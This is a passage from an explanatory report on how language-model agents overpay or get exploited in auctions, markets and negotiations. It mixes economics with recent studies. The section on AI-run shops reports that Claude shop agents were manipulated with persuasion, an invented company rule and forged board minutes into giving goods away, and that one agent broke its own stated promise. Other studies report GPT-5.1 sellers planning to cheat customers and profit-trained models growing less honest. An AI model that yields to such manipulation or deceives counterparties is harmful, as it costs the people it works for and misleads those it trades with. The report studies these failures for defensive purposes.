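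A simple program caught most of these mistakes by reading the values in the model's reasoning and flagging any bid that didn't match the best of them. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's bids raised recovery to between 84 and 100 percent. The program can't find errors in the values themselves, so it wouldn't detect an agent that didn't correct for winning and then bid consistently with its inflated estimate.

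A model may explain its bidding strategy well and still bid badly. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested different instructions on four older models in second-price auctions with private values. Laying out what would happen in each possible case roughly halved the bidding errors, but the models' written plans showed no matching gain in understanding. Other instructions changed the plans without improving the bids.

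### Newer models

Newer models bid better in private-value auctions. Zhu and colleagues also tested more capable models and found little room for improvement, because the models already bid close to their true values. GPT-5-mini's results show why we can't infer from this that they would also bid well in common-value auctions.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 models in a business simulation. Each model ran the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days, with tools for querying the business's records. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, making between $7,275 and $7,749 compared with the rule's $6,412. A scripted expert made $10,795.

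The models erred by buying too little, the opposite of overbidding. In a closer study of nine models, each bought 5 to 42 percent less than the fixed rule. They also failed to act on their own figures. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 percent of that amount. In 323 runs where late or missing deliveries drove customers away, the models noted the connection 69 times but protected all their customers within three days only 12 times. An agent that notices a problem without acting on it could see that it keeps overpaying and go on bidding as before.

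*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) has models compete to sell to simulated customers. Claude Opus 4.7 made 1,756 offers to sell at cost, which earn nothing even when they win. In its written reasoning, it described 45 percent of these offers as a way to avoid losses and 32 percent as giving up. Rankings depended on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 led the main benchmark but came last of three on profit in a small test with adversarial customers.

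Neither simulation includes a common-value auction, so they don't show whether models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 adjust their bids for the fact that a winning bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. The older results suggest that a test of this should vary the number of rivals, because both people and GPT-4o could profit in small auctions but lose money in larger ones.

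## Quoting prices to people who know more

An agent with no rivals can still overpay if the seller knows what the item is worth and can refuse the offer. The standard demonstration is the company-purchase problem, which Samuelson and Bazerman gave to business students in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (1984). A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely. Only the owners know this value. The company would be worth 50 percent more to the buyer, who makes a single offer. The owners accept if the offer is at least what the company is worth to them.

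A buyer who offers $60 loses an average of $15 per purchase, because the owners accept only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Those companies are worth an average of $30 to their owners and therefore $45 to the buyer. Most people expect the offer to make $15 because they reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and therefore $75 to the buyer. As in Akerlof's used-car market, an offer of p attracts companies worth 0.75p on average to the buyer, so the best offer is zero.

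### How people did

Thaler reports that over 90 percent of Samuelson and Bazerman's participants made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Playing for real money lowered the offers only a little. *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse* (Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, 1991) studied whether practice helps. In the version Thaler describes, 69 students made 20 offers each and saw the company's true value after each one. Five learned to offer $1 or less. The feedback is hard to learn from because one purchase in three makes a profit at any offer up to $100. An agent that learns from its own results has the same difficulty.

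Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the seller to test whether people overbid because they misjudge what sellers think. Participants named a bid and picked one of 100 face-down cards. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the card's value. They still overbid, and many did so even when there were only two possible values. With cards worth 20 or 119, for example, the only bids worth considering are 20 and 119. On average, bidding 20 gains 5 and bidding 119 loses 14.75. When Charness and Levin presented the choice as simple lotteries, about 80 percent of people chose correctly. An agent may also do better if it lists what it would receive at each possible value before making an offer.

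The same neglect can also make offers too low. *Cursed Rationalizability* discusses an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which the company's value to its owners lies between X and X + R. A naive buyer, who ignores what acceptance reveals, offers 1.25X + 0.375R. The best offer is the lower of 2X and X + R. If values run from $10 to $100, the naive offer is $46.25 and the best is $20. If they run from $40 to $100, the naive offer is $72.50 and the best is $80, so the naive buyer misses profitable purchases. In both kinds of case, people's offers were off in the predicted direction, and by more than the formula implies.

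No published study appears to have tested language models on the company-purchase problem. The original is a common teaching exercise, used for example in *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, so a model may have memorized that the answer is zero. A test should therefore use different numbers. With values from $40 to $100, a model that offered zero would miss an average profit of $6.67.

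An agent that sells to better-informed buyers has the reverse problem. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) points out that a buyer's acceptance should make the seller raise its estimate of the item's quality.

### A spread that covers the losses

If a trader quotes both a bid and an ask, informed people will buy from it when the value is high and sell to it when the value is low. It loses on these trades but can still break even, because other customers trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed how the spread makes these other customers cover those losses.

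Suppose a contract is worth either $110 or $90, with equal probability. A share m of traders know which, and buy or sell accordingly. The others buy or sell with equal probability. If the contract is worth $110, the chance that the next trader buys is m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If it is worth $90, the chance is (1 − m)/2. By Bayes' rule, a purchase therefore raises the probability of $110 from one half to (1 + m)/2, and the agent breaks even if its ask equals the contract's expected value given a purchase:

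ask = 110 × (1 + m)/2 + 90 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 + 10m

By the same reasoning, the break-even bid is 100 − 10m.

If 30 percent of traders are informed, the agent should ask $103 and bid $97. It then loses $7 on each sale to an informed buyer and makes an average of $3 on each sale to anyone else. Since 30 percent of buyers are informed, it breaks even on average. An agent that quoted $101 and $99 would lose an average of $2 per trade.

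The agent also has to change its quotes after each trade. One purchase at $103 raises the probability that the contract is worth $110 to 65 percent, so the new break-even ask is about $105.50 and the new bid is $100. If the agent leaves its ask at $103 and the next trader buys, it loses about $2.50 on average. If the next trader sells instead, the quotes return to $103 and $97.

These updates assume that traders act independently, which may be wrong when many of them are language models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market where language models saw a signal of an asset's true value. With neutral news, every order they placed pushed the price towards that value. The researchers then gave all the models the same commentary, which falsely said the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. When language models were the only traders,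 the share of orders in the right direction fell to between 42 and 68 percent, depending on the model. Ten purchases by similar models may therefore reflect one shared mistake, and a quoting agent that treated them as ten separate pieces of evidence would move its prices much too far.

The agent rarely knows m, but it can estimate m from markouts, which measure how prices move after its trades. In simulations from *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers tended to earn more as the informed share rose, because prices stayed closer to true value and moved more predictably. They did poorly when a small informed group suddenly corrected a badly mispriced market and left them holding assets they couldn't sell quickly.

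### Large orders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a single informed trader whose order is combined with those of ordinary customers. The market maker sees only the net total and moves its price in proportion to it. The price change per unit is the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by twice the standard deviation of ordinary customers' net orders. If those figures are $10 and 1,000 units, each unit bought raises the price by half a cent, and a net order to buy 1,000 units raises it by $5. The informed trader limits its order to avoid moving the price too far, so one round of trading reveals only part of what it knows. An agent that offers unlimited quantities at one price gives up the protection of a price that moves with order size.

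### Stale quotes

A quoting agent can lose money even to people with no private information. If public news raises a contract's value from $100 to $105 while the agent is still asking $101, the first person to buy makes $4 at the agent's expense. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why being fast doesn't fully solve this. The quoting firm is trying to withdraw its price while many other traders try to trade on it, so it will often be too late even if it is as fast as they are. A language model that takes several seconds to revise a quote will be too late almost every time, so its owner should leave withdrawals to a simpler program.

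Offering smaller quantities reduces these losses. Suppose news moves the value by $5 once an hour, and four ordinary customers an hour each trade one contract. If the agent offers one contract at a time and sets its quotes a distance s from the expected value, it earns 4s an hour from ordinary customers and loses 5 − s to a fast trader who acts on the news. It breaks even when these are equal, at s = $1. If it offers ten contracts, the fast trader takes all ten, while ordinary customers still want one each. The agent then breaks even when 4s = 10(5 − s), so s rises to about $3.57.

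Automated market makers, which are common on cryptocurrency exchanges, lose money in a similar way. They hold a pool of two assets and set prices by formula, often by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. A pool of 10 tokens and $1,000 quotes $100 per token. If the price elsewhere jumps to $121, arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, pay the pool $100 for about 0.91 tokens, which raises the pool's price to $121. Those tokens are worth $110, so the pool loses $10. If the outside price returns to $100, arbitrageurs sell the tokens back for $100 when they are worth about $91. The pool again holds 10 tokens and $1,000, but someone who had made the same trades at outside prices would be about $19 richer.

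Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, showed that a pool using this formula loses a fraction of its value each day equal to one eighth of the variance of the price's daily returns. If the price typically moves 5 percent a day, the pool loses about 0.03 percent of its value a day, or 11 percent a year. Trading fees have to cover this loss before the pool's owners make any profit.

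### When no price works

Wider spreads drive away ordinary customers, which leaves a higher proportion of informed ones. Suppose the most that ordinary traders will pay to trade, above or below the $100 average, is spread evenly from $0 to $10. If the agent sets its quotes s dollars from $100, a share 1 − s/10 of them still trade. The agent breaks even when its profit from them equals its loss to informed traders:

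(1 − m)(1 − s/10) × s = m × (10 − s), which gives s = 10m/(1 − m)

| Informed share of potential traders | Break-even distance if nobody leaves | Break-even distance if customers leave | Ordinary customers who still trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.00 | $1.11 | 89% |
| 30% | $3.00 | $4.29 | 57% |
| 45% | $4.50 | $8.18 | 18% |
| 50% | $5.00 | none | none |

When half the potential traders are informed, any quote that attracts trade loses money, so the agent should stop quoting. When 30 percent are informed, the agent makes a profit at any distance between $4.29 and $10, and without competitors it would earn the most at about $7.14.

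In Akerlof's used-car market, too, no price works. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) models the collapse of such a market step by step. Each time buyers lower their price, sellers with better goods leave, and the upper limit on quality falls. If a regulator enforces a minimum quality, the market can settle above that minimum, but only if buyers pay more than the average quality is worth to sellers. In the company-purchase problem, a minimum value of $20 would make an offer of $40 profitable, because the companies it attracted would be worth $45 on average to the buyer.

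### Inspections, warranties and refusals

A rough inspection can be enough to make trade possible. Suppose an inspector in the original company-purchase problem can tell the agent only whether a company is worth more or less than $50 to its owners. If it is worth less, the agent should offer nothing. If it is worth more, the agent can offer $100, which all the owners accept, and receive companies worth $112.50 to it on average. The agent then earns an average of $6.25 per company inspected, so the inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

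The inspection has to cover what the agent is unsure of. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes proof of the information behind a seller's price from proof that the seller's software followed an agreed pricing rule. The second kind can rule out unauthorised overcharging, but it doesn't show that the item is worth the price.

With a warranty, the seller bears the cost of poor quality. An owner might sell the agent a machine for $10,000 and promise to refund any shortfall when the agent resells it. If the machine resells for only $9,000, the owner refunds $1,000 and gains nothing by having hidden the fault. The warranty is worth less if the owner might not pay, and it gives the agent little reason to get a good resale price.

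A brief delay before trades become final gives the agent time to cancel stale quotes. The batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed have a similar effect, because they collect orders over a short interval and fill them all at one price. Neither protects the agent from a trader whose information is still private when the delay or interval ends.

The agent can also refuse certain counterparties or quote them worse prices. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) gives dealers a method for adjusting quotes to informed clients, and to clients who can infer from a quote whether the dealer needs to buy or sell. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a simpler rule, under which a buying agent in some settings stops buying from a seller after one confirmed bad purchase. Such rules work only if the agent can recognise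 a seller who returns under another name.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, the American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell, using computer forecasts of their prices. In the third quarter of 2021, it wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million for the next quarter and said it would close the home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices.

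American home prices were still rising in late 2021, though more slowly, so a falling national market doesn't explain the write-down. Opendoor, a larger competitor, reported no comparable write-down that quarter. It wrote down its homes by $573 million in the third quarter of 2022, after prices had started falling.

Zillow blamed forecast errors, which it told shareholders had gone in both directions. Such errors don't cancel out for a home buyer, because more owners accept when offers are too high. Suppose an agent's offers are 5 percent too high in half of all months and 5 percent too low in the others. If the high offers double its purchases and the low ones halve them, it overpays by 3 percent on average. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, up from about 3,800 in the second. Offers that were too high could explain part of that rise, but Zillow was also trying to expand.

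Adverse selection among individual homes is a separate problem. An owner knows about the damp basement or the noisy neighbour, which a pricing model may not account for. *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studied companies that use such models to make fast offers on homes. These companies concentrated their purchases in places where homes sell quickly and pricing models are accurate. The paper concludes that fast offers miss features that are hard to model, which exposes the buyer to adverse selection, and that the business is profitable only for homes that are easy to value and resell.

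The study makes it likely that adverse selection limited Zillow's business, but neither the study nor the company's accounts show how much of the $304 million adverse selection caused. A researcher could estimate this by comparing forecast errors on homes whose owners accepted with errors on all homes that received an offer in the same city and month. If forecasts were 4 percent too high for all homes with offers and 6 percent too high for those whose owners accepted, the market or the model would explain 4 percentage points and the owners' choices the other 2. Public records can supply later sale prices for many of the homes whose owners refused.

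### Language models with unequal information

Experiments in 2026 gave language-model agents less information than their counterparties, but most of them tested bargaining or fraud instead of adverse selection.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate markets for credence goods, services such as car repair where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Four expert sellers set prices for four customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem with equal probability and earned $10 if an expert solved it. A treatment that solved either problem cost the expert $6, and one that solved only the small problem cost $2. Customers who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

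When the agents met only once and no rules prevented cheating, customers stayed away unless the experts were told to maximise both sides' combined earnings. Experts given no goal, or told to maximise their own earnings, always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. When the rules required experts to solve the problem, every customer took part.

The customers paid attention to prices but not to the experts' incentives. In one version, experts had to charge for the treatment they gave. Experts with no stated goal charged about $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the full one, which earned them $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the full one. Customers should therefore have expected to get the cheap treatment. After paying for it, they would have had $1 on average, compared with $1.60 for staying away, but all of them took part. Self-interested experts charged $5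 and $9, which earned them $3 either way and gave them no reason to cheat. An honest expert at those prices would have left the customer with $3 on average, but no customers came.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part, but cheating by these two kinds of expert remained common. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds raised customers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated goal, but reduced them from $160 to $55 when the experts were self-interested. Customers would have earned $102 by not taking part.

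These customers lost money because experts chose to cheat after winning their business, which economists call moral hazard. In adverse selection, quality is fixed before the trade, and sellers use what they know about it to decide which items to offer. Both problems require the buyer to consider what the other side gains from a deal, and GPT-5.1 often failed to do that. This failure is a reason to test an agent for adverse selection, but it doesn't show how much the agent would lose.

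*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market where buyers couldn't see quality. One dishonest operator controlled up to nine of the twelve sellers, advertised poor cars as good ones, and replaced any identity whose reputation fell too low. With nine dishonest sellers, buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 gave them 10 to 17 percent of all revenue, so the buyers rejected many of the bad offers. They also bought less overall and made little systematic use of the sellers' reputations. With six dishonest sellers, telling Gemini buyers to check each listing's price and reputation against its claims cut those sellers' share by about 30 percent and brought the buyers close to breaking even. The dishonest sellers offered poor cars at any price, so the experiment tested whether buyers could detect fraud, not whether they understood how their own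 offers affect the quality they get.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five language models bargained over groceries, and sometimes only one side knew the other's limit price. The uninformed side got between 58 and 70 percent of the gains from trade. The informed side made misleading claims but tended to give way to the other's ambitious opening price. Samuelson and Bazerman had also found that informed people failed to use their full advantage. But an agent can't rely on this result when a seller may be hiding a defect, because the groceries' quality was never in doubt and the buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so there was always a price that benefited both sides. Training the models for profit made them stronger bargainers and less honest.

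In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a seller negotiated supply contracts with a buyer who knew more about demand. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, and the stronger ones in at most 0.6 percent. The paper recommends an automatic profit check for weaker models. In the company-purchase problem, however, an offer of $60 would pass a check based on the average value of $75. The check has to use the average value of the companies whose owners would accept the offer.

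## Counterparties who learn the agent's habits

A seller who knows how the agent makes decisions has an advantage in every sale to it, even when both sides agree on what the item is worth, whereas knowing about an item's hidden faults helps only in that one sale.

Suppose everyone knows that a machine resells for $10,000 and that dealers pay $8,000 for it. The agent opens at $9,000 and raises its offer by $200 each time the seller refuses, up to $10,000. A seller who doesn't know this rule may well accept $9,000, but one who has watched the agent buy other machines will refuse five times and get $10,000, leaving the agent with no profit. An inspection wouldn't help, because the agent has already valued the machine correctly.

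### Luring an agent that learns from its results

Fixed rules like this one are easy to spot, but an agent that adjusts its bids to its results can also be predictable. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers the same buyer one item in each of many rounds. The item's value to the buyer varies at random, and the buyer loses out despite being the only one who sees it.

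The buyer uses a no-regret algorithm, which means that its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the seller does. Regret is how much more the buyer would have earned with the best fixed rule in hindsight. A fixed rule always makes the same bid for the same value.

Many standard no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, that is, they rarely choose an option whose total past payoff is well below that of the best option. Multiplicative weights, for example, gives each option a weight that grows with its past payoff and picks options in proportion to their weights. The seller can exploit such an algorithm by making an option pay well early and badly later.

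Braverman and colleagues illustrate this with an example, scaled here to 1,200 rounds and dollars. An agent buys batches of advertising space. A batch is worth $25 to the agent in half of all rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter, for an average of $50. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $25 a round on average, or $30,000 in total.

Instead, the seller lets the agent bid either $0, which wins nothing, or $100, which wins the batch. A winning bid costs nothing for the first 600 rounds and $100 after that. The agent keeps a separate running total for each value and bids $100 as long as the total for that bid is not negative.

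| Value to the agent | Gain per free round | Loss per $100 round | Keeps buying until round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $0 | 1,200 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | 1,200 |
| $25 | $25 | $75 | 800 |

From round 601 to round 800 the agent buys every batch, which brings the seller $20,000. After that it buys half of them, which brings another $20,000. The seller earns $40,000 in total, a third more than with a fixed price, despite giving away half of the batches.

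The agent has no regret on its $50 rounds. It earns a total of zero on them, the same as if it had never bought. But if it had stopped buying when the free period ended, it would have kept about $7,500 from those rounds. Regret doesn't include this loss because it is measured only against rules that never change their bid.

With more bids to choose from, the seller can earn even more. It gives each bid a free period followed by an expensive one, timed so that the agent buys in every round but ends up with almost no net gain. Braverman and colleagues proved that the seller can bring its revenue arbitrarily close to the buyer's full expected value, which is $60,000 in the example. The seller can fix the whole schedule in advance without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed.

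The agent keeps paying $100 for something worth $25 because it doesn't know the schedule. According to the paper, it can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary.

### A learning algorithm that resists the scheme

In the example, the agent stops buying at round 800 when a batch is worth $25 but continues when it is worth $50. It would do better in the $50 rounds if it acted as it does in the $25 rounds.

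Braverman and colleagues built their remedy on this idea. For each value, the algorithm adds the option of bidding as it would at a lower value, and tracks how much that option would have earned. The agent then has low regret relative to its own behaviour at lower values as well as to every fixed bid. In the example, it stops buying in its $50 rounds soon after round 800. The seller earns $20,000 up to that point and about $10,000 afterwards, for a total of about $30,000, the same as a fixed price would have brought.

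This works in general because a buyer has no reason to misstate its value if it would not have done better by acting as if its value were lower. The seller then faces the same constraints as in an auction where bidders report their values truthfully, and with one buyer, the best it can do in such an auction is set a fixed price. The protection takes time to work, and the seller's possible extra revenue grows with the number of different values the agent must learn about, but it becomes negligible per round in the long run.

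Later work looks for similar protection in ordinary auction formats. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) gives an algorithm that has low regret and also protects the buyer against a seller who knows the algorithm and the distribution of the buyer's values. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) pursues the same goal for auctions with several bidders.

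Another approach is no-swap-regret learning, which checks, for each bid the agent has used, whether the agent would have earned more by replacing that bid with another one every time. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, reports that opponents cannot manipulate such learners in standard repeated games, where neither side has private information. In these games, an opponent can earn no more than it would by committing to one strategy and letting the agent respond as well as it can.

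### What the exploitation requires

The seller needs many rounds with the same buyer and must know roughly how the buyer learns, though not the exact algorithm. The buyer must ignore how its bids affect the seller's later terms. It loses nearly everything only if it is also willing to bid more than the item is worth to it.

An agent that never bids more than a batch is worth is safer, but it can still pay more than it needs to. Suppose the seller in the example accepts bids of $50 throughout, but accepts bids of $25 only after round 400, and the agent always pays what it bids. When a batch is worth $100, the agent keeps bidding $50 to the end, because that bid built up a lead while the $25 bid was winning nothing. After round 400, it therefore pays twice what it needs to for these batches. The seller earns $35,000.

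*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the main result to any number of similar buyers. This is harder for the seller, who must find out in each round which buyer values the item most. The paper's auction alternates between ordinary second-price rounds, in which each buyer learns which bid pays best at each value, and rounds with heavy surcharges on the winner. It takes almost the whole value from mean-based buyers. Cai and colleagues call the auction impractical, mainly because it depends on large overbids. They also found that the simple falling-price scheme isn't always best against several buyers who refuse to overbid.

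The risk also depends on the auction format. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that an opponent can't exploit mean-based learners this way in standard repeated first-price auctions where values are common knowledge. The risk is greatest when the seller can keep changing the rules or the reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept.

Search advertising has some of these features. Braverman and colleagues note that search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices, so a company that is the only bidder on its own name may face a reserve that depends on its past bids. They also cite a study of Bing that found most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning. This makes the buyer model plausible, but neither paper reports a real seller who used such a scheme.

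### Skewed bids for timber

US Forest Service timber auctions provide better field evidence of bidders exploiting a fixed rule. Firms bid a price for each species. The Forest Service multiplied these prices by its own estimates of how much of each species was on the tract, and the highest total won. But the winner paid for the timber it actually cut.

Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, explain how a firm could use this. Suppose the Forest Service estimates that a tract is half Douglas fir and half hemlock, but the firm's own survey finds 60 percent fir. If the firm bids $100 a unit for each species, its bid scores $100 a unit. If it bids $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock, its score is the same, but it expects to pay only $90. To do this, the firm needs to know more about the trees than the seller does, and it needs to know how the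 seller compares bids.

The study examined 697 ascending auctions in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990, on tracts with two main species. In 58 percent of sales, the winning bid was skewed towards the species that the Forest Service had overestimated, and the skew was larger when the Forest Service's error was larger. On average, the Forest Service collected about $36,500 (9 percent) less per sale than the winning bid. Most of this shortfall came from tracts that yielded less timber than estimated, and only about $9,300 came from the mix of species.

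Even the $9,300 overstates what the Forest Service lost. Firms that expected to pay less than they bid could afford to bid more, so competition returned most of the gain to the Forest Service. Athey and Levin found that larger errors in the estimates led to higher bids but almost no loss of revenue. The Forest Service also restricted skewing, for example by limiting how far a firm could raise its price for one species relative to the others.

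A purchasing agent has the same weakness if it compares suppliers by multiplying their unit prices by its own forecast of quantities. A supplier who expects the agent to need more spare parts than forecast can quote a low price for the machine and a high one for the parts. If only one supplier has noticed the error, competition won't force that supplier to pass the gain on to the agent through lower prices.

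### AI-run shops that gave goods away

Customers of AI-run shops have learned what the agents will agree to by asking. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Employees talked the agent into numerous discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25 percent staff discount, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

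Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the full revenue from a sale. The manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

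The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried both versions in late 2025. According to Joanna Stern's first-hand account, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the first version enforced its rules while only a few colleagues could message it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one used more than 140 messages to persuade it to hold a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. It ended up losing more than $1,000. The second version resisted for a while, until a journalist produced forged board minutes that suspended the manager's authority, and everything became free again.

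These customers knew no more than the agent about what a tungsten cube or a PlayStation costs, but they could try as often as they liked without penalty, and in the newsroom they could see in a shared channel what had worked for others. The incidents show that an agent can get much better at honest trade and remain easy to manipulate. They don't show how much a current model would lose to ordinary shoppers, because these customers were trying to break the system for fun and the models are now more than a year old.

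### Trading on other agents' habits

In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), six language-model agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset whose dividends justify a price of 60. The market price depends on the average forecast, and each agent earns more the closer its forecast is to that price. If five agents forecast 120 and one forecasts 60, the price is about 108. An agent that had predicted 60 for that period would earn nothing, although it was right about the asset's value.

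In each test, one stronger model joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, which tends to extrapolate trends and create bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash started with forecasts of 60, then began to predict what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 535.5 per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more gradually, and earned 320.1, compared with 405.8 for the Qwen agents.

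Saxena and colleagues describe Gemini as exploiting the weaker agents, but the experiment paid each agent for its own accuracy, so Gemini's earnings didn't come out of theirs. The result shows that an agent can earn more by predicting other agents' habits, and that a capable model doesn't always manage to do so. Gemini's presence also made the price swings sharper.

In a real market, a speculator can take money directly from trend-followers. Suppose everyone knows an asset is worth $100, and each unit bought or sold moves the price by half a cent. An agent buys 1,000 units whenever the price has risen by $3.

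1. A speculator buys 600 units, which raises the price to $103, at an average of $101.50.
2. The agent buys its 1,000 units, which raises the price to $108, at an average of $105.50.
3. The speculator sells its 600 units, which lowers the price to $105, at an average of $106.50.

The speculator makes $3,000. When other traders bring the price back to $100, the agent has lost $5,500. Without the agent's rule, the speculator would have made nothing by buying and selling.

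Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and two colleagues found that trading programs can learn a coordinated version of this. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises simulations in which several speculators, all programs that learn by trial and error and can plan ahead, receive information about an asset's changing value. When the value rises, they push the price up further than the news justifies, then sell to traders who follow the trend. They coordinate without communicating or being told to. Programs that only react to past results didn't produce this pattern, although in related simulations they learned to trade less aggressively, which kept one another's profits high.

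Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because, unlike people, such programs don't behave differently in a laboratory. But the rest of the market is also simulated. The underlying paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, assumes that there are few informed speculators and that the traders who could correct the price have limited means to do so. The scheme would probably earn less if there were more informed speculators or if those traders could do more to correct the price. Goldstein also notes that there are no data on which real traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check how common the scheme is.

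### Defences and what they cost

**Randomised bids.** An agent can make its next move harder to predict. In the opening example, it could walk away with a 20 percent chance after each refusal. A seller whose alternative is $8,000 gains $1,000 by accepting the first offer, but only $960 on average by refusing once and then accepting, so refusing is no longer the better choice. But the agent also loses a fifth of the remaining sellers at each step, including those who refused because they needed more.

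Randomising the bid itself can also be expensive. In the earlier first-price auction with three rivals, an agent that bids $84 or $92 at random earns $0.91 per auction, compared with $1.20 if it always bids $88. Randomising also doesn't stop a seller from exploiting a mean-based learner such as multiplicative weights, because that algorithm already chooses at random and the seller only needs to predict which option it will favour.

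**Limits per counterparty.** An agent could stop buying from a seller once its total profit with that seller has fallen $500 below its peak. In the advertising example, the agent would lose about $50 a round after the free period and stop after about ten rounds, keeping about $29,500. The seller would have given away 600 batches in return for $1,000. The rule would sometimes make the agent drop an honest seller after a run of bad luck. It also wouldn't help against the falling-price scheme, in which the agent overpays without ever making a loss.

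A shop needs a limit that customers can't talk the agent out of, such as a minimum price in the checkout software. The limit should cover everything a customer can get, including refunds, because Anthropic's manager agent cut discounts but then granted more refunds. In Anthropic's shop, forcing the sales agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting was among the most effective changes, though it raised prices and lengthened waits.

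An agent that gives each new result less weight won't change its behaviour after one or two staged bargains, but it will also take longer to notice that a good deal has turned bad. Cai and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms remain mean-based at almost any learning rate, so adjusting the rate doesn't remove the weakness.

Forgetting old results works better against the advertising scheme. If the agent counts only the last 100 rounds, it stops buying $25 batches after 25 expensive rounds and $50 batches after 50. The seller then earns $17,500 in total, far less than with a fixed price. However, the agent's estimates are noisier, with errors about three times as large as those from 1,000 rounds. A seller who knew how far back the agent looked could also try a shorter cycle.

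**Policy-regret learning.** Ordinary regret takes the seller's past terms as given. Policy regret accounts for how the seller would have responded if the agent had behaved differently all along. Using policy regret can make the agent easier to exploit. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) presents a selling scheme whose terms depend on how the buyer has behaved so far. The seller can set it to collect at least 90 percent of the average value from a buyer with no policy regret, or $45 a round in the advertising example. From an ordinary no-regret buyer, the same scheme guarantees only about 9 percent of what the best fixed price would earn.

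A seller can get a buyer that considers the future to pay a lot by threatening to withdraw good terms, but the threat doesn't affect a buyer that ignores the future. A more far-sighted agent therefore isn't necessarily safer, and its owner should choose the algorithm according to what the seller is able to do.

An agent can keep its reserve price secret, whether that is the lowest price it will accept as a seller or the highest it will pay as a buyer. This works poorly if the other side can make repeated offers. Someone who knows that the reserve lies between $0 and $1,000 can find it to within a dollar in ten offers by halving the range each time. The agent can prevent this by limiting the number of offers or changing the reserve between them, but a seller that does so will lose some honest buyers who would have paid enough on their next try.

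## Training a cautious agent from past data

The agents in those examples learned while they traded. An owner can instead train an agent on records of past bids and their results before it places any bids of its own, a method called offline reinforcement learning. The agent loses no money during training, but it can't try out its own bids to see what happens. The optimizer's curse also affects the training, because the standard methods pick the highest estimate at every step.

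### A maximum at every step

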